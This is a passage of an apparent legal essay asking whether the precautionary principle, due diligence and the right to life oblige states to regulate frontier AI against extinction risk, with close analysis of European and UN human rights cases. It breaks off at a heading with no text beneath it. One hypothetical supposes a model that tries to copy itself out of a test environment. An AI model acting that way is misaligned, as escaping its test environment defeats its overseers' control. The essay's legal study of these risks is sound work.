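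The remaining claim is that precaution is intrinsic to the international legal system. This claim is stronger for extinction than for fisheries or food. States cannot exist without people, so it would be strange if human survival did not matter in a legal system made up of states. Oyarzábal says that lawyers identify principles of this kind partly by deduction, which gives this reasoning some legitimacy. But the deduction shows only that survival matters, and someone who thinks governments should wait for better evidence before regulating AI may care about survival just as much. A rule that governments must not wait needs separate proof that states recognize it. So far, states have accepted such a rule one subject at a time, in clauses they negotiated and often weakened.

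Druzin and colleagues pass over much of this difficulty. After listing the environmental treaties, they write that precaution belongs to the general principles of international *environmental* law, a fairly modest claim. A few paragraphs later, they cite the agreements on chemicals, biotechnology and food safety as "support for a broad interpretation". When they turn to human rights, they drop the word "environmental" and describe precaution as "established as a matter of international law". The abstract also omits the word, calling precaution a general principle of international law.

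They do offer reasons for dropping it, mainly the later health treaties and the principle's original concern with human life. These are good reasons why precaution should apply to AI, but showing that it does apply would take a comparison of national laws or proof that states recognize it. Much of the support for the environmental claim also comes from authorities on customary law, including the 2011 opinion's reference to a "trend". The authors acknowledge the disagreement by citing *EC–Biotech* and other contrary authority in their footnotes, but the main text goes on as if they had resolved it.

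### From the environment to AI

Two of the authorities that Druzin and colleagues cite appear to disagree about whether precaution extends beyond the environment. Sands and Peel write that it has widespread support across "a broad range of subject areas" and plays a role outside the environmental field. Arie Trouwborst, a Dutch environmental lawyer, wrote in 2007 that in general international law its reach is "restricted to the environment". Within that field, he accepted the strong duty that Druzin and colleagues need, under which states must take effective and proportionate action despite uncertainty where there are reasonable grounds for concern about serious or irreversible environmental harm.

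The two views can be reconciled. Sands and Peel point to the use of precaution in other fields, of which the WTO's food safety agreement is an example, while Trouwborst was describing the law that applies when no treaty does. States wrote precaution into food treaties, so it can play a large part in food law without being a rule for every dangerous technology. No treaty contains it for AI, so the relevant question is the one Trouwborst addressed, whether precaution binds states without a treaty. His answer is nearly twenty years old and the law may have changed since, but the two law of the sea opinions do not contradict him, because they are about the marine environment.

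If a frontier model helped somebody design a dangerous virus, the virus could count as a living modified organism under the Cartagena Protocol. A party could then take precautions against importing it even if scientists were unsure what it would do. But the protocol would not cover the model that designed it, or the training run that produced the model. The protocol also does not bind the United States, which has not joined it or the conventions on biodiversity, persistent chemicals and the law of the sea.

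States have not yet agreed that the precautionary principle covers AI. An advocate might argue that it already does by reading "environment" broadly, since the International Court of Justice said in 1996 that the environment represents the living space and the health of human beings, including generations unborn. Extinction would certainly affect those, but wars and bad hospitals also do so on a smaller scale, and environmental principles are not thought to govern hospitals. It seems more honest to argue that precaution should extend to AI because the reasons for it apply there too.

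A European Parliament resolution on robotics from February 2017, several years before ChatGPT, comes closest to official agreement that the precautionary principle applies to AI. Druzin and colleagues quote a passage that calls on the European Commission and the member states to ensure that AI and robotics reach the market only after safety evaluations "in compliance with the precautionary principle". An annexed code of conduct asks engineers to follow the same principle in their research, which is closer than market release to the point where a frontier model might first escape control.

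The resolution is weak evidence of law, however, because the Parliament was recommending legislation to the Commission that it could not enact alone, and the code was voluntary. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act also counts against a legal duty. It was aimed at systems whose risks "have already materialised or are likely to materialise in the near future", a passage that Druzin and colleagues quote. A legislator that felt bound to act on uncertain and distant threats would be unlikely to describe its target that way. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI requires each party to assess the need for a moratorium or ban on certain uses, but this is not a rule about how to act when scientists disagree, since it covers only uses that the party considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

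Under current law, the precautionary principle therefore does not on its own require states to regulate AI. A court could extend it for sensible reasons, but would be making new law. Anyone arguing for a duty would need another legal basis for applying precaution.

### Precaution as part of due diligence

The more promising route is to treat precaution as part of what other duties already require. Many international duties demand due diligence, or reasonable effort, and a reasonable government does not ignore a credible warning just because the evidence is incomplete or experts are divided. On this view, precaution binds states through those duties, so nobody has to prove that it is customary law or a general principle of law.

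The main authority is the 2011 seabed opinion, given by a chamber of ITLOS. The chamber said that precaution is "an integral part of the general obligation of due diligence" of sponsoring states, even where the mining regulations do not apply. A sponsor that disregarded "plausible indications of potential risks" would breach the obligation. The standard contract in one of the two sets of regulations left precaution out, but the chamber held that sponsors still had to make their companies adopt it. In 2024 ITLOS again required states to apply precaution as part of due diligence. A University of Auckland commentary lists precaution among the factors that set the standard of due diligence in the International Court of Justice's 2025 opinion on climate change.

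The Institut de Droit International (2025), a long-established association of international lawyers, adopted the same view in a resolution on the environment beyond national borders. When an activity may cause serious or irreversible harm, due diligence "encompasses the taking of appropriate precautionary measures". The standard also depends on the probability of harm, the state of scientific knowledge, the available technology and each state's resources. For AI, it would require more of the United States, which has frontier developers and the expertise to examine them, than of a small country that has neither.

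This reasoning avoids several problems with a free-standing principle. Even if the United States kept denying that precaution is customary law, it would still have to perform its other duties with reasonable care. The approach also depends less on the type of threat, because states owe due diligence in many fields. Oyarzábal (2026) notes in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* that the Commission's first report traces the concept through environmental law, human rights law and other fields. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* considers it for computer networks, where the harm need not involve pollution.

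Nearly all the legal authorities that treat precaution as part of due diligence concern the environment. A government could therefore accept that it owes due diligence over AI but deny that this includes precaution. This objection is weaker than the equivalent objection to a free-standing precautionary principle, because the judges in 2011 were explaining what it means to take care when evidence is insufficient, and their explanation does not depend on the marine setting. If a state may not disregard plausible signs of danger to life on the ocean floor, it would be odd to let it disregard equally plausible signs of danger to everyone alive. However, no international court has yet applied this reasoning to AI.

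A more important limit is that due diligence depends on some other duty. *Due Diligence at a Crossroads* (Ridings, 2026) describes how scholars have stopped regarding it as a separate customary duty and now tend to see it as a standard attached to another duty, such as the duty to prevent genocide. Ridings is the International Law Commission's special rapporteur on the subject, and the Commission debated her first report only in June and July 2026, so its own view may change. If she is right about the direction of the law, anyone who argues that states must exercise due diligence over AI needs to specify which duty they would be performing. The right to life and the duty not to harm other states are the obvious candidates.

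On this basis, the argument by Druzin and colleagues must drop its second premise, that precaution is a general principle extending beyond the environment, but it can still support a narrower claim. A state that already has a duty to protect life from dangerous activities may not use scientific disagreement as an excuse for inaction. It must investigate the danger and respond in proportion to what it finds. Suppose a government learns that a developer's latest model tried to copy itself out of a test environment, and its advisers disagree about whether this was a harmless quirk. The government could not simply wait for them to agree. It would have to investigate further and might have to impose temporary safeguards in the meantime, but it would not have to keep the model off the market until the developer had proved it safe.

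Most of the practical content therefore survives, but the main legal difficulty becomes when the duty begins. A state that sponsors a mining company has a duty to prevent damage from the moment it becomes the sponsor, and precaution affects how much effort that duty demands. The duty to protect life may arise only once a threat reaches a certain level. If that level is the "real and immediate risk" of the *Osman* case, a government could argue that the risk of extinction from AI has never reached it, so the question of reasonable effort does not arise. Precaution would answer this argument only if it could also affect when the duty begins, and the seabed opinion does not decide whether it can.

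## The right to life and the duty to regulate dangerous activities

The duty to protect life is one of the duties that could require states to exercise due diligence over AI. The main human rights treaties contain it in some form, and the European Court of Human Rights has explained in several cases what it requires of a state that allows dangerous activities on its territory.

### The treaties and the claim of custom

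Under Article 6(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, every human being has the inherent right to life, this right "shall be protected by law", and no one may be arbitrarily deprived of life. Article 4 of the American Convention on Human Rights is very similar. Article 2 of the European Convention also begins with protection by law, but then forbids intentional killing and lists exceptions. Article 4 of the African Charter describes human beings as inviolable and forbids arbitrary deprivation of life, but does not mention protection by law. The African Commission has interpreted the Charter as making states answerable for violations by private actors too, including companies.

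The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it, and neither country is a party to any of the regional treaties. The argument therefore has to rely on customary law in China's case. Druzin and colleagues say that the right to life is custom because states universally recognise it. The customary status of the ban on arbitrary killing is hardly in doubt. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 36* even describes obligations in Article 6 as "peremptory", a term for rules that states cannot set aside even by treaty.

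A customary duty to regulate dangerous private business is harder to prove. Nearly every state licenses airlines and power stations, so there is plenty of state practice, but a government may do this without believing that international law requires it. States' general recognition of the right to life does not establish *opinio juris* for each duty that treaty bodies have since derived from it. This makes the case against China weaker than the case against the United States.

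### A government's own AI and private developers

If a defence ministry trains a frontier model itself, the ban on arbitrary killing applies directly to the ministry. Druzin and colleagues treat a killing as arbitrary if the law does not provide for it, it is out of proportion to its purpose, or a less harmful means was available. No purpose could justify extinction, so they conclude that states must design their AI to respect the right to life. If engineers can't achieve this, states must consider whether their AI programmes are compatible with that right.

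This reasoning judges the ministry by the worst possible outcome of its project. The ministry is taking a risk, perhaps a small one, and the Committee does not treat every risk as a deprivation of life. It defines deprivation as "life-terminating harm or injury" that is intentional, or otherwise foreseeable and preventable, and adds that this means more than an injury or the threat of one. The ban would plainly cover a government that released a system it expected to kill people, but it is much less useful against a research programme that will probably harm nobody.

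The ban also does not bind private developers such as OpenAI, which human rights law regulates only through the state. The government's positive obligation still applies to their AI, because it does not depend on who controls the system.

### General Comment No. 36

The Committee's general comment on Article 6 runs to 70 paragraphs, many of them on the death penalty. A handful matter for AI.

In paragraph 7, the Committee requires states to exercise due diligence against killings by people and companies whose conduct is not attributable to the state. The duty extends to "reasonably foreseeable threats", and a state can violate Article 6 even if nobody dies. The argument about extinction depends heavily on that last point, but the Committee offers little support for it. Its endnote cites three cases about people who survived actual violence. In the first, *Chongwe v. Zambia*, police had shot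 and wounded an opposition politician. A government that leaves an AI laboratory unregulated is much further from killing anyone than the police were in that case.

In paragraph 18, the Committee reads the phrase "protected by law" as requiring states to adopt laws or other measures against "all reasonably foreseeable threats", including those from private actors. Paragraph 21 limits this duty to reasonable measures that do not place a disproportionate burden on the state. Most of its examples involve murderers and armed groups, but the Committee also calls for "continuous supervision" of private hospitals, transport companies and security firms. AI developers are more similar to these organizations than to armed groups.

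Paragraph 22 covers companies based in a state's territory and foreign companies operating there, so the United States would have to protect people from a Chinese developer's laboratory in California as well as from an American developer's. The paragraph also extends the duty to effects on people abroad, which is more controversial.

In paragraph 26, the Committee addresses general conditions in society, including industrial accidents, rather than particular threats. It recommends disaster plans for events such as radioactive accidents and "massive cyberattacks resulting in disruption of essential services". An AI system that escaped human control might well cause such an attack. But the Committee says only that states "should" make these plans, whereas it uses "must" and "are obliged" in paragraphs 18 and 21.

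Paragraph 62, on the environment, also uses "should". Druzin and colleagues call it perhaps the most significant part of the comment. The last in its long list of environmental measures is that States should "pay due regard to the precautionary approach". The Committee reasons that environmental law should inform the content of Article 6, and that body of law already included precaution. AI has no comparable body of law, so paragraph 62 is a helpful model for Druzin and colleagues but does not itself apply precaution to AI.

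Paragraph 65 comes closest to the subject. The Committee considers that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" should not be developed and put into operation unless it has been established that their use conforms with Article 6. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the weapon, before anyone is hurt. However, the Committee was worried about machines deciding whom to kill and about who would be responsible. Sancin (2024), in *Agora*, describes an article by Yuval Shany, the comment's lead author, that examines three objections to military AI: such systems may fail to apply the laws of war, standards of protection may slip, and machines would take over life-and-death decisions. None of these is about losing control of a general-purpose model. Sancin also found that nobody had yet researched the relationship between AI and the right to life in depth.

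The next paragraph, on nuclear and other weapons of mass destruction, gets less attention from writers on AI than it deserves. The Committee requires states to stop the proliferation of these weapons, keep them from private groups and protect people against their accidental use. It evidently thinks the right to life covers dangers "on a catastrophic scale", including accidents that may never happen. But it ties these duties to states' existing international obligations, and several treaties cover nuclear weapons.

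The comment's authority is disputed. Shany was the Committee's chair and its rapporteur for the comment when it adopted the text in October 2018 (UN Geneva, 2018). IDPC's *UN Human Rights Committee publishes new general comment on the 'right to life'* (2018) quotes him calling the comment, which he had drafted, a "rich and authoritative statement" of states' obligations. In the *Diallo* case of 2010, the International Court of Justice said that it should give "great weight" to the Committee's interpretation of the Covenant but did not have to follow it.

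In October 2017, the United States objected to parts of the Human Rights Committee's draft General Comment No. 36 on the right to life. It rejected the Committee's view of states' duties to people outside their territory and disputed what the Committee wrote about private conduct. These objections do not release the United States from Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but they make it hard to claim that all parties to the Covenant have accepted the Committee's reading. Such acceptance would have given the reading more force than the Committee can give it alone. An advocate has a stronger argument where courts have independently reached the same result.

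### The rubbish tip at Ümraniye

The leading judgment on dangerous activities is the European Court of Human Rights' *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). From the early 1970s, four districts of Istanbul dumped household waste on a slope in Ümraniye. Nobody lived within about three kilometres at first, but people gradually built unauthorised houses around the tip. Maşallah Öneryıldız built one in 1988 and lived there with twelve relatives.

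In April 1991 the district council asked a local court to appoint experts to inspect the site. The experts reported on 7 May that houses stood fifty metres from the mountain of refuse, that the site had no means of preventing a methane explosion, and that the gas had to be collected and burnt under supervision. Four councils received the report that month. Three applied to have it set aside but did not pursue the matter. The prime minister's Environment Office urged the authorities to fix the problems, but the city council opposed the recommendation. In August 1992 the mayor of Ümraniye asked a court to close the tip temporarily. The city council opposed this too. It was planning new sites, due to be finished in 1993.

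The district council eventually announced that dumping would stop on 15 May 1993. On 28 April, almost two years after the experts' report, methane exploded and the refuse buried about ten houses. Thirty-nine people died, including nine of Öneryıldız's relatives. A Turkish court later gave the two mayors suspended fines worth about €10 for neglecting their duties.

The European Court of Human Rights has held that the duty to safeguard life under Article 2 covers every public or private activity that could endanger life, and especially industrial activities that are dangerous by nature. Turkey had argued for a narrower scope. It said the right to life could not cover every accident, because merely living near an airport, a nuclear power station or a munitions factory might then amount to a violation. Article 2 still applies when the risk is uncertain, though the degree of uncertainty affects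 whether the state breached its duty.

The Court said this duty first requires a state to have laws and an administration that effectively deter threats to life. For dangerous activities, the state also needs regulations suited to the activity's special features, particularly "the level of the potential risk to human lives". These regulations must "govern the licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision of the activity", compel everyone concerned to take practical measures to protect the people at risk, and provide procedures for finding faults and errors. The Court particularly stressed the public's right to information.

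Turkey had issued regulations on solid waste two months before the experts' report, but the tip did not comply with them, and there was no coherent system of supervision to ensure that this was corrected. The Court also found that the authorities knew or ought to have known of a "real and immediate risk", the test from *Osman*, and so should have taken practical steps at the site. It accepted that judges must not impose an impossible or disproportionate burden on governments, which have to set priorities. But a gas-extraction system installed in time could have worked without diverting excessive resources. The Court found a violation of the right to life, and a second violation because the criminal proceedings had never dealt with responsibility for the deaths.

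The judgment contains two duties that writers on AI sometimes treat as one. The first is to regulate a dangerous activity in general, which the Court derived from the nature of the activity. The second is to take specific measures once the authorities should know of a real and immediate risk to particular people. Turkey breached both. A state might owe the first duty over AI even if the danger were too uncertain or remote to trigger the second, which would make it less difficult to determine when the duty to protect life begins.

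### Mudslides and a reservoir

The Court extended this reasoning to natural hazards in *Budayeva and Others v. Russia* (2008). Tyrnyauz, a town in the Caucasus, had a dam to hold back mudslides, but a mudslide badly damaged it in August 1999. Within days, according to the Court, the director of a state institute that monitored mountain hazards called for repairs and an early warning system. Mudslides struck the town in July 2000. The official death toll was eight, while the applicants put it at 27, according to Caucasian Knot's *European Court obliges Russia to pay for consequences of mudslide in Kabardino-Balkaria* (2008). The Court found that Russia had violated the right to life by failing both to protect people and to investigate properly.

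Druzin and colleagues use *Budayeva* to show that a threat to life need not come from a human being, so the duty could cover an AI system that nobody controls any longer. That seems right, but an advocate hardly needs this argument, because a company would have built the system and the danger would be man-made. Treating AI as a natural disaster would weaken the duty, since the Court in *Budayeva* gave governments more latitude over weather than over dangerous human activities.

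*Kolyadenko and Others v. Russia*, decided in 2012, involved both a natural and a man-made hazard. During exceptionally heavy rain in Vladivostok in August 2001, the operators of a reservoir released water into a river whose channel the authorities had allowed to fill with debris. The flood put the applicants in danger, and the Court found a violation of their right to life even though they survived. The case is therefore better support than *Chongwe* for the idea that a state can fail to protect life without anyone dying. It is also closer to AI, because it concerned careless management of a man-made installation. However, the flood had already happened, so the judges did not have to estimate the likelihood of a future disaster.

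### From the rubbish tip to an AI developer

The elements of *Öneryıldız* correspond to the position of a frontier AI developer roughly as follows.

| Element | Ümraniye | Frontier AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Storing waste that produces methane | Training and running models whose abilities are hard to predict |
| Warning | A court-appointed committee's report on one site | Public warnings by many researchers, which others dispute |
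| Official knowledge | Councils, governor and Environment Office all informed | Some governments have acknowledged the risk |
| Who ran it | Public authorities | Private companies, mostly |
| People at risk | Residents of nearby slums | Everyone |
| Available remedy | Gas extraction, a standard technique | Licensing, testing and supervision, with uncertain effect |
| Harm | 39 deaths | No deaths on a large scale from loss of control |

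The Court's general rule covers private as well as public activities, although the Court said that Turkey had a duty "especially" because the authorities had set up the tip themselves. Ownership does affect who holds the relevant information. At Ümraniye the public authorities had it, whereas a government that wanted to supervise a frontier AI company would first have to make the company disclose it.

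The difference between the two hazards is more serious, because nobody can yet name an affordable measure that would probably prevent loss of control of AI. Engineers understood how methane builds up in rubbish and how to remove it, and Turkish regulations already required the necessary pipes, so the judges could name such a measure. A court could still require a government to investigate the danger of AI and supervise the laboratories, but it would struggle to say which further step the government had unreasonably failed to take.

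This gap might be narrower if frontier AI counted as a dangerous activity because of better-understood hazards, such as helping someone attack a hospital's computers or make a biological weapon. The state would then need a licensing and supervision regime whatever it thought about extinction, and the Court's formula would require that regime to take account of the potential risk to life. A regulator already inspecting a laboratory for those hazards could also look for signs of extinction risk at modest extra cost. But not every safeguard against extinction would necessarily be compulsory, since the duty is strongest for the hazards that made the activity count as dangerous.

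The size of the threatened population also matters. The people of Ümraniye lived beside an identifiable site, and the government could have warned or moved them, but people threatened with extinction would have nowhere to go. It would be perverse if a government owed protection to a few hundred people living beside a rubbish tip but none to its whole population. Yet the more specific duties the Court has recognised arose for people it could distinguish from the general public, and a claimant who is in the same danger as everyone else may find it hard to show that the state has wronged them in particular.

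The judges in all three cases also ruled years after the disaster. Once the tip had exploded, Turkey could hardly deny that the danger was real. A court asked about extinction would have to accept disputed predictions as sufficient evidence, and none of these judgments shows how it should do that.

### Whether the United States is in breach

The United States is the natural target for a claim under Article 6, because it has ratified the Covenant and many of the leading developers are based there. Article 6 requires states to protect life from reasonably foreseeable threats, including those from private actors. A claimant could argue that the American government has foreseen this threat, since a 2023 White House update of the national AI research plan mentioned "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence. On this argument, the United States is failing to protect life if it allows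 companies to develop such systems without licensing and supervision, which are ordinary measures that any government can take.

Much of this is sound. The US government could not defend itself by denying that it owes duties to foreigners, because human extinction would also kill everyone in the United States. A change of president would not help it either, because the knowledge and the obligation belong to the state.

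The argument about foresight is weaker. One sentence in a research plan shows that officials had heard of the danger, whereas the experts at Ümraniye had described how and where the explosion would happen. "Existential risk" can also mean a permanent setback that some people survive. The United States could repeat its objections to the Committee's views on private conduct, or argue that it has chosen other reasonable means, a choice that human rights bodies usually respect. The claim that it must examine the danger and have some system for supervising developers is still fairly strong. To show a breach, an advocate would also have to establish how likely and near the threat must be, and compare the duty with the American law in force at the time.

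### The objection that human rights law is the wrong tool

The legal scholar Hin-Yan Liu doubts that human rights are adequate to the challenges of AI. According to Druzin and colleagues, he thinks human rights have a monopoly on the assessment of harm to people, which lawyers need to break to use a wider range of barriers against harm.

Human rights procedures are designed for people who say that a state has injured them. An official inquiry establishes the facts, the state pays compensation, and prosecutors may charge whoever was responsible. Öneryıldız could bring a complaint about the explosion at the rubbish tip because he had survived it. Extinction would leave no survivors to complain, and before it happened, the harm would be a risk shared by the whole population. Human rights judges are also reluctant to choose between technical policies, so even a successful claim might produce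 only a general instruction to regulate better.

The objection is more convincing against court claims than against the duty itself. Governments must obey Article 6 whether or not anyone sues, and the Committee already applies it to dangers that affect whole societies, such as epidemics and nuclear weapons. Safety regulation of the kind the Court described in *Öneryıldız* also protects people without anyone having to identify in advance who would otherwise have died.

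Liu's argument, as Druzin and colleagues report it, is compatible with states having a duty under human rights law. He wants other protections to be available as well. A treaty limiting the training of frontier models would be one, and a state could join it partly to perform its duty to protect life. He warns that lawyers who have found a human rights duty may stop looking for anything better suited to the problem.

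## How likely and how near a threat must be

A government can accept that it must protect life from dangerous activities and still argue that extinction by AI is too unlikely or too distant to require action now. Whether that argument succeeds depends on which test a court or treaty body applies. They use at least three, and the same danger can meet one but not another.

### Three tests

The strictest test is "real and immediate risk", which the European Court of Human Rights applied in *Osman*. In 1988 a schoolteacher who had become obsessed with a pupil wounded the boy and shot his father dead. The family had to show that the police should have known of a real and immediate risk to one or more identified people and had not taken reasonable steps against it. The Court found no violation because the family could not identify a moment when the police should have realised that the teacher was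 about to kill.

The European Court of Human Rights often writes "imminent" instead of "immediate" in cases about dangerous activities. It explained the words "real" and "imminent" in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (2025), a judgment about toxic waste near Naples. A risk is real if there is a "serious, genuine and sufficiently ascertainable" threat to life, and imminence involves closeness in both space and time. The Court thought a general rule might be impossible and attached no percentage to either word.

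The Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 36 covers "reasonably foreseeable" threats and does not require them to be immediate. A threat can therefore qualify even if it is ten years away and the government does not know who will die. The lowest threshold is "plausible indications of potential risks", from the 2011 seabed opinion, but that opinion applied it only to states that already had a duty.

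| Test | How likely | How soon | Who is at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and immediate risk | Serious and ascertainable | Close in time, or possible at any moment | Identified people in *Osman*, residents near a hazard in later cases |
| Reasonably foreseeable threat | Enough for a reasonable government to anticipate | No stated limit | Anyone the state must protect |
| Plausible indications of risk | Some credible evidence, even if insufficient | No stated limit | No human victim needed |

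"Immediate" does not always mean soon. The rubbish tip at Ümraniye exploded nearly two years after experts warned about it, and the Court still called the risk immediate. The methane was already there and could have caught fire on any day. In *Kurt v. Austria* (2021), about a father who killed his son after his wife had reported him for violence, the Court said that judges should take the features of domestic violence into account when deciding whether a risk is immediate. An advocate could ask for similar flexibility over AI by arguing that a dangerous system might escape during any large training run. But the experts at Ümraniye had found the gas, and the advocate would need comparable evidence that a system now in training could do what people fear.

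### Nuclear weapons and modified maize

In June 1995 President Jacques Chirac announced a new series of underground nuclear tests in the South Pacific. Two residents of Tahiti complained to the UN Human Rights Committee about radiation and argued that the explosions would crack the atolls further and make a catastrophic accident more likely. France replied that several independent missions had inspected the site and that caesium levels in French Polynesia were a third of those in France. France had carried out six tests by the time the Committee decided the case, *Mrs. Vaihere Bordes and Mr. John Temeharo v. France*, in 1996.

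The Committee held that the complainants had not shown a "real threat" to their own lives. It described the claim about a catastrophic accident as "highly controversial even in concerned scientific circles" and said it could not ascertain whether the claim was correct. This passage is a serious problem for any complaint about AI. Under the precautionary principle, disagreement among scientists does not excuse inaction, but here it helped the state. The European Commission of Human Rights, which then screened cases for the European Court, was no more receptive to complaints about the same tests. European Sources Online reports that the Commission found "mere suspicion or conjecture" insufficient and declined to judge the scientific validity of the complainants' reports.

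In *Aalbersberg and 2,084 other Dutch citizens v. Netherlands* (2006), the complainants told the UN Human Rights Committee that their government's willingness to cooperate in using nuclear weapons put many lives at risk, including their own. They said that imminence had to mean something different when the danger was nuclear destruction. The Committee did not take up that suggestion. It asked whether there was an existing or imminent violation "specific to each of them", found none, and declared the complaint inadmissible. It had already rejected a complaint by 6,588 Dutch citizens who objected to nuclear cruise missiles (UN Human Rights Committee, 1993).

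Invoking the precautionary principle also made no difference in *André Brun v. France* (2006), a case before the UN Human Rights Committee. A French court had convicted Brun after he joined about 200 people in destroying a trial plot of genetically modified maize. He argued that the precautionary principle applied because nobody knew the long-term risks of such crops. The Committee did not discuss the principle. It replied that nobody may challenge a policy in the abstract, and that the trials posed no imminent threat to Brun's own life.

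These decisions were all about who may complain, so they damage the argument for a duty less than they first appear to. Only a victim can bring a case to the Committee, and the complainants were not victims. France and the Netherlands may still have owed people protection. In *Bordes* the Committee repeated that nuclear weapons are among the greatest threats to the right to life, and General Comment No. 36 now lists duties to control them. States can apparently have a duty to deal with a danger even when it is too general for a complaint. A sceptic can fairly object that such a duty rests on the Committee's general statements, and that no decided case shows what would breach it.

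### Rising seas

Climate cases come closer to AI in one respect, because the worst harm lies in the future. New Zealand deported Ioane Teitiota to Kiribati, a low-lying Pacific state, in September 2015. According to GI-ESCR, a human rights organisation, he argued that Kiribati would be uninhabitable within 10 to 15 years. The UN Human Rights Committee accepted that he had shown enough of a risk for it to consider his complaint, but then asked only whether New Zealand's assessment had been clearly arbitrary or mistaken. A New Zealand tribunal had found that the danger to his life remained "firmly in the realm of conjecture or surmise", and the Committee let the result stand.

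The Committee also said that the risk had to be personal and could not come merely from general conditions in a country, "except in the most extreme cases". Extinction would surely be such a case, since everyone would face the same risk. But the exception comes from deportation law, where the question is whether one person may be sent to a particular place. The Committee has not said that the exception also applies when people at home ask their own government for protection.

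*Billy v. Australia* (2022) gives only limited support for a duty to prevent future deaths. Indigenous people from four low-lying islands in the Torres Strait complained that Australia had done too little to protect them from climate change. The UN Human Rights Committee found that Australia had violated their rights to private and family life and to minority culture, but not their right to life.

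The Committee accepted that climate change can be a reasonably foreseeable threat to life, but the claim failed because the islanders had not shown that they faced "physical endangerment or extreme precarity", now or as a foreseeable risk. They expected their islands to become uninhabitable in 10 to 15 years, and the Committee thought this left Australia time to protect them or, if necessary, move them. Australia was already building sea walls and had spent A$15 million on Boigu, where the works included a wall just over a kilometre long. The Committee could not conclude that such measures would be insufficient.

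Opinio Juris' *Why Did the UN Human Rights Committee Refuse Broader Protections* (2022) criticises the majority for using a strict standard meant for deportation cases like Teitiota's, when nobody was deporting the islanders. Several members of the Committee dissented on the right to life, including Vasilka Sancin, who later wrote about AI and General Comment No. 36. The criticism seems right, because a strict standard makes some sense when a government must decide whether it can safely send one person abroad, but much less when the government itself controls the protective measures.

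Even so, the United States could use *Billy* to argue that there is still time to act on AI. But Australia could point to a seawall project with a budget and a completion date. Time helps prevent loss of control over AI only if someone is using it to develop safeguards and has some idea of which ones to build. The decision also slightly helps advocates of regulation, because the islanders had been raising the danger since the 1990s and the Committee treated Australia's delay as a breach of their other rights. But the sea was already damaging their homes, gardens and graveyards, whereas an AI that causes extinction may do no comparable damage beforehand.

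The European Court of Human Rights has been strict about climate change too. In December 2025 it rejected a complaint about Austria's refusal to ban the sale of fossil fuels. It found that the three individual applicants had not provided evidence that climate change affected them personally (*Inadmissibility decision concerning Austria*, 2025).

### The collider that might destroy the Earth

Courts have considered extinction directly only in the litigation over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva. Opponents feared that it would create tiny black holes that would grow and swallow the planet. They asked the European Court of Human Rights for an urgent order to stop the launch planned for 10 September 2008. The Court refused, but SWI swissinfo.ch's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reports that the complaint about the right to life was still undecided,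 and Science 2.0 adds that the Court gave no reasons for the refusal. The refusal is therefore almost no guide to how probable a catastrophe must be. An American appeals court dismissed a similar case in August 2010, partly because a speculative fear of future harm did not count as an injury.

A German woman living in Zurich, about 220 kilometres from the Large Hadron Collider, wanted her government to use its membership of CERN, the organisation that runs the collider, to limit the energy of the collisions until somebody had disproved the danger that they would destroy the planet. She said that in the worst case the planet had less than five years left. Germany's constitutional court refused to hear her complaint and gave its reasons (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010).

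The decision is far more favourable to precaution than the headline suggests. The judges held that the greater the potential harm to life, the lower the probability at which the state must act. If a scientific project could cause a disaster of apocalyptic proportions, it must be possible to rule that disaster out for practical purposes, given current science and technology. If experts discuss a comprehensible way such a disaster could happen, or at least cannot completely exclude it, the state must take suitable precautions and stop any part it is itself taking in the dangerous activity.

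The woman lost because she had not shown that there was any danger to assess. She relied partly on ideas that, by her own account, nobody had published or even outlined. The judges also noted that physicists who thought a disaster possible claimed only that nobody had refuted their models, while most physicists ruled out the assumptions behind those models. Cosmic rays have always produced similar collisions in the atmosphere without harming the Earth, and certain dense stars could not exist if tiny black holes destroyed celestial bodies. The court would not accept the size of the feared disaster as a substitute for a coherent account of how it would happen, because anybody could then block any experiment by inventing a catastrophe.

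The court also left the scientific judgment to the government. Officials must use the available sources of knowledge and consider every tenable scientific view, but they need not follow each one, and judges should not replace a responsible assessment with their own. The appeal court in Münster had relied on CERN's safety reports of 2003 and 2008, according to Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says*. The decision not to admit the complaint rested on German constitutional law, so it binds no other country. It is useful as an example of how judges might assess claims about extinction without accepting or ignoring all of them.

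### Cases that relax the test

*Tătar v. Romania* (2009) concerned a father and son who lived near a gold mine that used cyanide to process ore. In January 2000 a dam broke, and contaminated water reached the rivers. The son had asthma but could not prove that the mine had made it worse. The European Court of Human Rights still found a violation because Romania had not properly assessed the risks, and the Court referred to the precautionary principle. However, it decided the case under the right to private and family life, which can be violated without any danger of death.

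*Cannavacciuolo* extended similar reasoning to the right to life. For decades, criminal groups and businesses dumped, buried and burnt hazardous waste in an area of 90 municipalities where about 2.9 million people lived. A parliamentary commission reported rising cancer rates there in 1996. An informer described the buried waste to another commission in 1997, but the state kept his testimony secret until 2013. Italy argued that the applicants could not prove that the pollution had caused any particular illness.

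The European Court of Human Rights did not require that proof. It was enough that the applicants had lived in the affected area for a long time. Scientific uncertainty about the effect on each person did not remove the state's duty to protect them, because investigating the danger was one of the most important parts of that duty. Otherwise a state could fail to investigate and then use the lack of evidence to deny that it had a duty. Heri (2025), a commentator on the Court, describes this as a "risk-based approach to causality". Francis Taylor Building, a set of barristers' chambers, reports in *Putting Out Fires* (2025) that this was the first time the Court had found that environmental pollution violated the right to life.

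The argument about failing to investigate applies well to AI, because governments that never examine frontier models can always say that nobody has shown the models to be dangerous. But the judges in *Cannavacciuolo* relaxed the proof of causation only after finding a danger that nobody disputed. Italy accepted that dioxins and heavy metals threaten health. The existence of the danger from AI is disputed, and the judgment doesn't decide whether precaution can make up for that lack of agreement.

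Under *Öneryıldız*, states seemed to have a general duty to regulate dangerous activities even when no one faced an immediate risk. In *Cannavacciuolo*, however, the Court said that the right to life applies to an inherently dangerous activity only if there is a "real and imminent" risk. If that is now the rule, the European duty would not exist without such a risk. One might read the passage more narrowly, as a condition only for individual applicants who rely on the right, since Italian citizens were asking the Court to find that their own rights had been violated. Either way, it would be unwise for an advocate to assume that the general duty to regulate applies without an imminent risk.

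### What states know about AI

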